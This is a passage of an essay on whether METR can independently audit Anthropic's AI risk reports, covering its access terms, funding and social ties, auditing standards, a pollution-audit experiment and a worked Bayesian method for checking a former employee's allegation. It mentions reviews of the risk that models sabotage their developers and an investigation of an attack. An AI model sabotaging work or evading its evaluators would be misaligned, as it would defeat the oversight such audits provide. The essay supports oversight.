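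METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR describes no interviews with former employees, who could have said whether they had made such a report.

The two organisations had a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication. It made no changes. An earlier version listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. METR says Anthropic had addressed many of the issues, some by revising its report and others in discussion. A suspicious reader might instead think that METR had softened its criticism. METR could support its explanation by publishing the earlier list, with any secrets removed.

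Later reviews used similar evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five non-public passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had to approve any non-public evidence before it was published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company with that power can weaken the public case for a conclusion without changing the conclusion. METR has an incentive not to dispute every item, and in its report on the Hugging Face attack it acknowledged that concern about developers' willingness to cooperate had affected some of its judgements.

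### Employee-like access

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 goes much further. Infobae reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

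According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as these terms were negotiated. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Anthropic places its evaluators in three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, so SecureBio does not meet at least the last of these conditions. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

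Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but they don't change who can end the arrangement. Experts who spoke to Reuters were also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

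Better access may also make it harder for auditors to stay independent. Six people who work beside Anthropic's staff every day will learn things a visitor would miss, but they may also become friends with the staff.

### Which ties are confirmed

Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator in his September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, and several writers then examined METR's connections. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. El Destape reported in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised METR's links to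 people and investors connected with Anthropic.

Barrabi's New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026) traced METR's roots to key figures in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The article is slanted, as its headline shows, but the connections could still be real. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR's money comes indirectly from Anthropic shares. A forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, says that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and Christiano later ran the organisation that METR grew out of.

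| Tie | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| METR employs former staff of AI companies | METR's founder worked at OpenAI; El Destape reports others from Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Confirmed for OpenAI, reported for the others |
| METR staff have friends at AI companies and share a research centre with some of their employees | METR's own disclosure, which Gyges quotes | Confirmed by METR |
| Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky | A commenter whom Protos cites | Publicly known, but it links Anthropic to a funder, not to METR |
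| Dario Amodei shared a house with Christiano | The forum post | Reported, and it was before METR existed |
| Anthropic shares help to fund METR | Bass's analysis | Unproven |

The evidence for the several steps in Bass's claim is uneven. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, did invest in Anthropic. He has said that his foundation holds all of his shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. Protos calculates that it could have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion.

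The next claim is that this money reaches METR through Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, but Protos did not verify it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine money from different donors. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing every large donation and asking the pooled funds whose money they passed on.

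Even if some of METR's funding came from Anthropic shares, its staff would not necessarily have an incentive to please the company. That would depend on how much they relied on the donor and whether they expected to lose the donation if they wrote a harsh review. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but its list of supporters doesn't show how much each gave.

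METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although the companies give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens". This policy is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic pays for METR's reviews, but it doesn't address Gyges's main evidence, which is about friendships and a shared office.

### Sympathy for a company, its critics or a view of AI risk

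METR's critics mostly worry that it sympathises with Anthropic, but an auditor can also sympathise with a company's critics. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. She left in 2022 after three years there. She thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests of AI models, and that she could press for safer practices more effectively from outside. Someone at OpenAI might therefore have the opposite worry to Gyges, that METR sympathises too little with the company it audits.

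An auditor may also sympathise with a view of AI risk. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and Anthropic's leaders say similar things. This shared view could make METR too trusting of their motives, or lead it to ask more about sabotage by models than about privacy or discrimination. The view could also make METR reluctant to believe any company that calls its models safe. In 2025 METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, which is some evidence that its fears about AI in general don't determine its findings.

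A single result rarely shows which way an auditor leans. On 5 November 2026, the day METR published its fifth review, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The group in the headline was probably METR. The finding was awkward for Amodei, but it does not clear METR of favouritism, because Anthropic was selling shares to the public that month and some investors may have been glad to hear that its work was speeding up.

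Government auditors have a more systematic way to think about these leanings. The Yellow Book, GAO's manual, lists seven threats to an auditor's independence, and four of them are relevant here:

- *Self-interest*: the auditor could gain or lose something, such as money or a future job.
- *Familiarity*: the auditor has a close or long relationship with people at the audited organisation.
- *Undue influence*: someone outside the audit team puts pressure on its judgement.
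- *Bias*: political, ideological, social or other convictions lead the auditor to a position that isn't objective.

The manual therefore treats a strong conviction as a threat, just as it does a shareholding. Auditors may have opinions, but they have to identify each threat, judge how serious it is, alone and together with the others, and apply safeguards where necessary. If the threats are still too serious, they should not do the audit. The test is whether a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that the auditor's objectivity had suffered.

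METR's work at Anthropic raises all four threats to some degree. Its staff may want further access or a job at the company, some have friends there, Anthropic can require redactions, and METR's founders started it because they were worried about AI. Under the Yellow Book, METR could still do the work if it reduced these threats enough, but it would have to record the significant ones and how it had dealt with them.

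### What the evaluators' own rules cover

METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that staff write down any potential conflict in detail and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading about it. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest. The test is broad enough to cover friendships and beliefs, but METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would react. People who have worked in AI safety for years may find a shared office unremarkable, while Gyges does not. METR could ask a few people from outside the field to apply the test instead.

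Anthropic's criterion is narrower but easier to check. Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company. For example, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, they may not own Anthropic shares or receive funding from the company. An evaluator who sold her shares last month and hopes to join Anthropic next month would meet both conditions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether an evaluator meets the criterion.

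The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a common standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, a company must not have organisational or financial control over its evaluators, and evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also includes a checklist for evaluators to publish. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the standard.

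Bak-Coleman first objects to the word "simultaneously" in the checklist question about whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can answer no, as can someone negotiating a job there. He reports that METR answered no for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, while one person on the assessment was in talks with the company about a job. His source is METR's disclosures, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. He also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's move.

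Scientific journals usually look back further. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1's general rule about potential conflicts might also cover a recent job or an offer, and a conscientious evaluator would mention them. But a checklist is meant to remind people of things they might overlook, and one more question would close this gap.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. His example is Goodfire, one of the outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing company join a discussion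 but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

His other objections concern friends, relatives and colleagues; donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies; and evaluators' hope of being invited back. AEF-1 can't do much about that hope, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. He argues in both articles that the connections matter even if everyone is honest, because the public has to find the arrangement credible. Public credibility is a fair standard for legitimacy, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular finding is wrong, since many of the people he connects may never have discussed an evaluation with one another.

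Other organisations in the field disagree about whether to disclose friendships. Coefficient Giving asks staff who investigate grants to disclose family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors wherever these overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the policy of the AI news site Transformer, bars reporters from directly covering a company where their spouse works, but says the site won't disclose friendships. In a small field, listing every friend would make disclosures long and rather useless. Listing former partners and housemates would be more manageable, and Gyges points out that such a relationship would generally disqualify an accountant.

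No outside body enforces any of these rules. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures would not by themselves make auditors independent, but they would let a former employee report an auditor they had seen give in to a company.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit, though not in AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233:

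- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

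Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the auditors' characters can't explain the whole difference. This suggests that replacing METR's staff with people who have no friends at Anthropic would not be enough if Anthropic still chose its evaluator and could end the arrangement.

The comparison with the Gujarat auditors has limits. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it lacks their most direct reason to please a client. It also publishes its reasoning, which other researchers can criticise. Technicians can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument measures whether managers listen to their safety team. A second team could still recount the agents in a sample of transcripts or repeat a fifth of the tests on a model.

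The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Random assignment would also be difficult in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

### Safeguards against money and relationships

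*Disclosure* is the easiest safeguard to adopt. It lets readers see an evaluator's relevant ties and decide how much to trust its report. But it leaves those ties in place, and readers can't easily tell how much a shared office, for example, should lower their confidence. It can also put candid evaluators at a disadvantage. METR's own disclosure gave Gyges some of the best evidence against METR, and an evaluator that had disclosed nothing might have attracted less criticism. Requiring every evaluator to answer the same questions, even when the answer is "none", would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

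*Recusal* takes a person with a conflict off the work. This works well for a spouse at the company or a job offer from it, because someone else can take over, but not for a conflict that the whole organisation shares. If METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to continue its research, all its staff have that interest, however they divide the work. Full recusal can also deprive an audit of useful knowledge. Under a rule like the heart associations', a former OpenAI researcher could still tell colleagues which records to request and what an internal term means, then leave them to decide what the records prove.

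A *cooling-off period* bars people from auditing a company for some time after they leave it. This reduces the influence of fresh grievances and loyalties and gives people time to sell shares, but it doesn't remove old friendships or beliefs, and people's knowledge goes out of date while they wait. If evaluators turned PNAS's 48 months into a ban, someone who left OpenAI in mid-2024 could not assess it until mid-2028. A year might be a better compromise, especially if the person may still advise. Auditors should also have to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed. That rule would have made the job talks during METR's November assessment pointless, or forced the person to choose between the job and the audit.

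In *pooled funding*, companies pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies create such a fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator would then no longer lose its income by upsetting one company. But the companies might all prefer mild evaluators, and the Forum could favour them if it ran the fund. In Gujarat, neither the plants nor their industry association chose the auditors. Pooled funding would also do little for METR's independence, because METR already refuses company money and depends on companies for access instead.

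### Safeguards against conviction

The rules about money and jobs hardly affect an auditor who is convinced that AI companies are reckless, or that Anthropic is the responsible one. The next four safeguards are meant to reveal such convictions or limit their effect. AI evaluators could adopt them without a company's permission, except where a second team needs access.

The first rule is to *record predictions in advance*. Before seeing the evidence, each auditor writes down what they expect to find, how confident they are and what would change their mind. They date the predictions and publish them with the report. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a company skipped a safety test, and still puts it at 75% after the logs show that the test ran on schedule. She may have a good reason to distrust the logs, but her colleagues now know to ask for it. A longer record is more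 informative because it can show a pattern. If she gives accusations against companies an 80% chance on average, and only half prove true over thirty audits, she is probably too ready to believe them.

In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to predict its models' performance more often, to calibrate expectations and notice surprises. METR could also make predictions before its own inquiries. Before the Hugging Face investigation, for example, Ajeya Cotra could have recorded how serious she expected the attack to be, so that readers could see how much the transcripts changed her mind. But predictions work poorly for claims that nobody ever settles, such as whether a company's leaders care about safety. They also don't stop auditors from looking mainly for evidence that they were right.

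*Grading statements with the names removed* tests whether auditors judge the speaker or the evidence. A colleague who won't do any grading collects statements from managers, current staff and former staff, removes names and employers, and rewrites the statements in a similar style. The colleague keeps the explanation of how each person knew what they reported. Some auditors grade the statements in this form, and others grade them with the names attached.

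In an invented example, auditors who see the speakers' names rate former employees 3.9 out of 5 for reliability on average and managers 2.6. Auditors who don't see the names give 3.3 and 3.2. The gap shrinks from 1.3 to 0.1, which suggests that most of it came from what the auditors thought of the two groups. Managers may have stronger reasons to mislead, so the gap isn't necessarily prejudice, but the auditors should then be able to name those reasons in each case. Hiding names fails when a detail identifies the speaker, as it often would at a small company, and it can't correct for a biased choice of whom to interview.

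A *second team with opposite views* can examine the same records. One team might think AI could well cause a catastrophe, and the other that such fears are exaggerated. They would agree beforehand on the questions and on what counts as evidence for each answer. If both found that a company had released a model before its safety review finished, readers could be fairly sure that neither team's beliefs had produced the finding. If they disagreed, readers could see from their reports whether they disputed the facts or only how much the facts mattered.

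The Hugging Face inquiry lacked this kind of check, because Ryan Greenblatt, the one investigator from outside METR, shared many of his co-authors' concerns about AI. A company might resist a second team because it would have to show its secrets to more people. Two teams can also make the same mistake if the company gives both the same incomplete records, so their agreement is much better evidence that the auditors were unbiased than that the company hid nothing.

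*Published dissent* lets an auditor who disagrees with colleagues say so in the report. This catches conclusions that the group reached through deference or fatigue, and shows readers which findings were close calls. METR already publishes its disagreements with Anthropic, and its 2025 review sorted them by how much they threatened the company's conclusions. But the review gave the view of METR as a whole, so readers can't tell whether its reviewers were divided. Each of the six people now working inside Anthropic could add a paragraph under their own name, subject to the same redaction rules as the rest of the report. This wouldn't help if no one disagreed, and a team recruited from one circle of friends might be unanimous on the questions where outsiders most doubt its judgement.

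## How to check a former employee's claim, with a worked example

Rules about auditors' financial interests, friendships and beliefs can limit their bias, but auditors still have to decide whether a former employee's claim is true. To do this, they can combine methods used by government auditors, intelligence services and political scientists.

In this invented example, a developer's safety policy requires it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who used to work on the testing team tells an investigator that the company skipped this test before releasing a model in June. She says that her managers wanted to meet the launch date and that they regard safety tests as a formality.

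### Splitting up the account

The engineer has made at least four claims: that the policy required the test for this model, that nobody ran it before the release, that managers dropped it to meet the launch date, and that managers regard such tests as a formality. Any of these could be wrong while the others are right. For example, if the policy lets the company rely on results from an earlier, similar model, the company could have skipped the test without breaking the policy. The investigator should write each claim as a single sentence and ask the engineer to correct the wording.

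The investigator then records how the engineer knows each thing she claims, with the date of the event and the date she learned of it. The engineer says she would normally have prepared the test and never saw any results. She knows directly that she didn't run it, and infers that nobody else did. She heard the head of product say on 2 June that the launch date would not move, but nobody at that meeting mentioned the biological test, so the link between the two is also an inference. Her remark about a formality is a judgement, and the investigator should ask which events led her to it.

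The investigator should also write down any motives she has to hurt or protect the company. Suppose the company turned her down for a promotion in the spring, but she still owns shares in it. The investigator should list both facts before looking at any records, because otherwise someone who dislikes what the records show may look for motives to explain it away.

### Looking for records

Auditors generally consider testimony the least reliable evidence for establishing facts, according to Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*, but it can provide leads that no other source offers. The engineer may help most by telling the investigator which records to ask for.

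Before asking, the investigator should work out which records would exist if the engineer is right and which would exist if she is wrong. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives advice for political scientists who use interviews and documents to explain a single event. It recommends comparing a claim with specific rival explanations rather than only asking what one would expect if the claim were false, because it could be false in many ways. The engineer's claim has at least two innocent rival explanations.

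| Record | If the company skipped the test | If a contractor ran it | If the company reused an earlier model's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing logs before the release | No run of the test | Perhaps no run, if the contractor used its own computers | No run on the new model |
| Test report | None | A dated report on the new model | A report on the earlier model |
| Release checklist | A blank, a waiver or a signature with nothing behind it | A signature and a reference to the report | A note explaining the reuse |
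| Payments | None for this test | An invoice | None for this test |

If the logs contain no run of the test, that is strong evidence that the testing team didn't run it, but very weak evidence that a contractor didn't. An investigator who has only the logs should ask about contractors before drawing a conclusion. A missing report also means little if the company never keeps such reports. The investigator can check this by requesting the same records for the previous release.

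Documents from the source need checking too. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user accused an unnamed food delivery company of rigging its platform against customers. The user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave the company, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When the journalist Casey Newton asked for proof, the user sent a picture of an Uber Eats staff badge and some internal documents. The badge was AI-generated and the documents were fake, as Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reported. Newton spotted the fraud, but other investigators might not have.

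GAO considers original documents generally more reliable than copies, and evidence auditors obtain themselves more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. If the engineer has a copy of an email, the best check is to get the company's own copy from its mail system. If the company refuses, someone else who received the email may be able to confirm it. When a document is authentic, the source's character can be almost irrelevant, as it was with OpenAI's signed exit papers.

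### Asking other people and the company

A second source is most useful if they learned of the matter in a different way. In the invented case, this could be a colleague who booked computing time for the testing team and knows that nobody requested any for the biological test. Someone who says that "everyone knew" may have heard it from the engineer. Similarly, many of the allegations in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati. The investigator should ask each person when they learned of the matter, who told them, and whether they have discussed it with anyone since.

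Two people can be independent sources for one claim and not for another. The colleague may know about the bookings from his own work but have heard about the managers' reasons from the engineer. Timing can help establish who influenced whom, though it is rarely conclusive. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper had already printed in May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article.

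People who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistake. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but all took the same poor medical course. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among doctors who trained separately. In the study's experiments, people trusted sources less once they learned that the sources' backgrounds overlapped. Two safety researchers with the same mentor might likewise both say that a company "skipped" a test when it had reused earlier results.

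The investigator should also look for former staff who disagree with the engineer, and can start by asking her who would. A former manager might produce the missing test report. Or he might agree that nobody ran the test but say it would have been pointless, because the model was less capable than its predecessor. In that case, someone with no wish to help her would have supported her claim about the test, and the remaining dispute would be whether skipping it was reasonable.

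Before publishing, the investigator should put the specific claims to the company and give it enough time to search its records. The investigator should ask whether anyone ran the biological test on this model before its release, who ran it and where the results are, because any company will say yes if asked whether it takes safety seriously. GAO requires auditors who use information from officials to find out what was done to make sure it was reliable. Auditors may also ask managers to confirm in writing that the information is accurate and complete.

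### Grading the source and the claim

The Admiralty code offers a compact way to record the results. British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. It grades the source with a letter and the information with a number:

- The letters run from A for a completely reliable source to E for an unreliable one. F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability.
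- The numbers run from 1 for information that independent sources confirm to 5 for improbable information. A 6 means that nobody can judge whether it is true.

The letter depends largely on whether the source has provided good information before. The engineer has never spoken to an investigator, so she gets an F, however senior or likeable she is. Her claim about the test might start as a 3, "possibly true", and become a 1 if the colleague and the company's logs confirm it. The resulting grade, F1, accurately describes a confirmed claim from an untested source, though it may look contradictory. Each claim needs its own number, because her claim about the managers' motive could stay at 3.

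People who use the code often choose matching grades, such as A1 or B2, which suggests that their opinion of the source affects their opinion of the information. Readers can also interpret the grades inconsistently. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people from outside the profession to rate information that carried these grades, and repeated some of the questions. Answers were least consistent when the letter and number clashed completely or matched completely. The same reader may therefore interpret F1 differently on different days, so an AI auditor should add a sentence explaining each grade.

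One can also reasonably object to grading the source and the claim entirely separately. In the model that Madsen and colleagues tested, someone who hears an unlikely claim from an unfamiliar source should believe the claim a little more and trust the source a little less. If other independent sources then say the same, trust in the original source should recover. Participants in the experiments revised their opinions roughly this way. An investigator can do the same, as long as the same doubt isn't counted in both the source's letter grade and the claim's number grade.

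### Writing down what remains unknown

GAO divides a finding into up to four parts: the *criteria* (what should have happened), the *condition* (what did happen), the *cause* and the *effect*. Auditors need to develop only the parts that their question requires. This is useful in the engineer's case because the evidence for each part is likely to differ in strength. A fair summary might read:

> The company's policy required the test, but its logs contain no run before the release. Two former employees with separate knowledge say nobody ran it. One of them believes managers dropped it to meet the launch date. The company denies this but has not given another reason. The auditors could not establish who made the decision or whether the model was dangerous.

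This shows readers that the condition is well supported but the cause is not. The last sentence also keeps them from assuming that a model is dangerous just because nobody tested it.

### Protecting the source

The engineer may agree to speak only if the company doesn't find out. An investigator can know her name and keep it from everyone else, but this makes her account harder to verify. Readers can't consider her motives if they don't know who she is. The investigator also has to avoid questions that could expose her, so the company can't respond to those parts of her account. For example, if only four people attended the meeting on 2 June, asking about it would almost identify her.

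To avoid drawing attention to the June model, the investigator can request the test records for every release in the past year. This takes longer, and the company may object that the request is too broad. Publishing a document can also expose the former employee if the company's systems record who opened it. The report could describe her as "a former employee who worked on testing at the time". Readers would then understand how she knew, but the company could also work out which team she was on, so the investigator should agree the exact description with her before publication.

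If she hides her name from the investigator as well, the investigator can't easily tell her from a hoaxer. Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in technology and government, tries to solve part of this problem. Users of its online "safe" can ask its lawyers to do nothing with their information unless someone else raises similar concerns, as TIME reported when the safe opened in January 2025. If both people consent, Psst puts them in touch. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* says that speaking as a group better protects their identities. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a version that first verifies that each person is an insider, then keeps their accounts encrypted until enough of them match on company and subject.

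A match shows that two insiders have similar concerns, but they may have heard the same rumour. It is harder to find out whether they did once they have met and compared memories, so an investigator who wants to count them as separate sources needs a statement from each before they meet. Waiting for a match also risks losing evidence. If the engineer is the only one who comes forward, her account may stay locked until the company has deleted the logs that could confirm it.

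### Putting numbers on the claim

Simple arithmetic shows how much each kind of evidence could add. The numbers are all assumptions chosen for illustration, and none comes from a real company. The calculation covers only one of the engineer's claims, that nobody ran the test before the release.

Suppose that, before hearing any evidence, the investigator writes down a 30% chance that the claim is true, and then interviews the engineer. If the company skipped the test, there is a 60% chance that she would say so. If it didn't, there is a 15% chance that she would still say it did, because she is mistaken or lying. The likelihood ratio for her statement is 0.6 divided by 0.15, which is 4.

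Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X", because the investigator knows that the source said it but not that it is true. The two percentages therefore already reflect her motives and her basis for the claim. An investigator who lowers the result again because of the source's grievance would count it twice.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

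> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. Here, 1.71 divided by 2.71 is 63%, so on these assumptions the engineer's word makes the claim more likely than not, but there is still a 37% chance that it is false.

Each row of the next table adds one more piece of evidence to her account. The colleague is as likely as she is to report a skipped test, both if the test was skipped and if it was not.

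| Evidence added to the engineer's account | Likelihood ratio of the addition | Probability that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 63% |
| A colleague who knows independently and agrees | 4 | 87% |
| A colleague who only repeats what she told him | 1 | 63% |
| A colleague with an even chance of only repeating her | 1.39 | About 70% |
| A colleague who knows independently and doesn't support her | 0.47 | 45% |
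| An internal document | 20 | 97% |

A colleague who only repeats the engineer's claim adds no evidence, because he would say the same thing whether or not she was right. If there is an even chance that he is doing this, the investigator has to average the two possibilities. If the company skipped the test, the chance that he agrees with her is half of 100% plus half of 60%, or 80%. If it didn't, the chance is half of 100% plus half of 15%, or 57.5%. The ratio of 80 to 57.5 is 1.39, so his agreement raises the probability that the company skipped the test from 63% to 70%. It would have risen to 87% if he were known to be independent, so doubt about a source's independence can remove most of that source's value.

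The colleague who doesn't support her has a 40% chance of saying nothing about a skipped test if the company skipped it, and an 85% chance if it didn't. The ratio of these chances is 0.47, so his silence lowers the probability that the company skipped the test to 45%. Fear of a lawsuit would bring the ratio closer to 1. An investigator who never looks for colleagues like him will tend to be too confident.

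The document might be an email in which a manager writes that the model will be released without the test. Suppose the chance of finding such an email is 40% if the company skipped the test and 2% if it didn't, perhaps because someone ran the test after all. This gives the ratio of 20. If the only copy comes from the engineer and the investigator can't rule out a forgery, the 2% might rise to 10%. The ratio would then fall to 4, and the email would be no stronger as evidence than an independent colleague's word.

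### Critics among 200 former staff

The ratio of 4 assumes that the investigator chose to interview the engineer, for example by contacting everyone on the testing team. It would be misleading if the investigator had waited for somebody to complain, because a company with many former employees will probably have some who accuse it of almost anything.

Suppose 200 people have left the company, and each decides independently whether to allege that it skipped the test. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of making the allegation if the company ran the test and a 3% chance if it didn't. The chance that all 200 stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 200 if the company ran the test, and 0.97 to the power of 200 if it didn't. The chance that at least one person makes the allegation is therefore 87% if it is false and nearly 100% if it is true.

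The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, which raises the probability from 30% to 33%, so the accusation alone should hardly change anyone's mind. If the former employee also names a document or a date, the investigator can check it, and the result may change the probability a lot.

The number of accusers can be much more informative. On these assumptions, we would expect about two allegations if the company ran the test and about six if it skipped it. The chance of exactly six is 1.2% if the company ran the test and 16% if it didn't. Six allegations are therefore about 14 times as likely if the company skipped the test, which raises the probability that it did from 30% to 86%. But the investigator has to know that there were exactly six, which requires counting all the former staff who made the allegation, including any who did so privately.

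The calculation fails if the six know each other. One may have persuaded the rest, or all six may have believed the same mistaken story. Suppose that 198 of the former staff belong to 33 groups of six friends, and that each group either signs a joint letter or stays silent. If a group has a 1% chance of signing when the allegation is false and a 3% chance when it is true, then exactly one letter with six signatures is only about 1.6 times as likely when the allegation is true as when it is false. The probability that the allegation is true then rises from 30% to 40%, rather than to 86%.

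Real letters usually fall in between. The signatories may have checked each other's facts, and some may have seen the problem themselves. The investigator can ask each of them separately which statements they know to be true and how they know. If three were on different teams and each tried to find the test results, the letter is much stronger evidence than its harshest critics claim.

### The danger of invented precision

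Small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. If former staff have a 2% chance of making a false allegation instead of 1%, the ratio for six independent allegations falls from about 14 to about 1.6, and the probability falls from 86% to 40%. Nobody knows whether the true figure at any AI company is 1% or 2%, so neither result is very reliable.

Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that assigning numbers to this kind of evidence is partly arbitrary. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the smallest difference in degree of belief that people can reliably detect is between even odds and odds of about five to four, or between 50% and about 56%. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat 63% as meaningfully different from 65%.

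One of their remedies is to repeat the calculation from different starting points. If the investigator had started at 10% instead of 30%, the engineer's account would have raised the probability to 31%. Starting at 50% would have given 80%. Adding the email raises these results to 90% and 99%. People who start with different probabilities could therefore still disagree widely after hearing the engineer, but they should all take the claim seriously once they have seen a genuine email.

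Another remedy is to publish the likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting point. This is more transparent, but the ratios are also the auditor's opinions, and a reader who thinks the engineer is unreliable has no reason to accept a ratio of 4. The numbers are perhaps most useful for showing where people disagree. The company and its critics might agree on everything except how likely the engineer would be to make the accusation if it were false. They could then look into her past statements and how she would have known about a contractor's work, instead of arguing about whether she is a good person.

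For most published findings, "probably" and a description of the evidence are enough, and the arithmetic can stay in the auditor's notes. If auditors print a figure such as 97%, they should print their assumptions next to it, because readers otherwise can't tell that the document's ratio of 20 was a guess.
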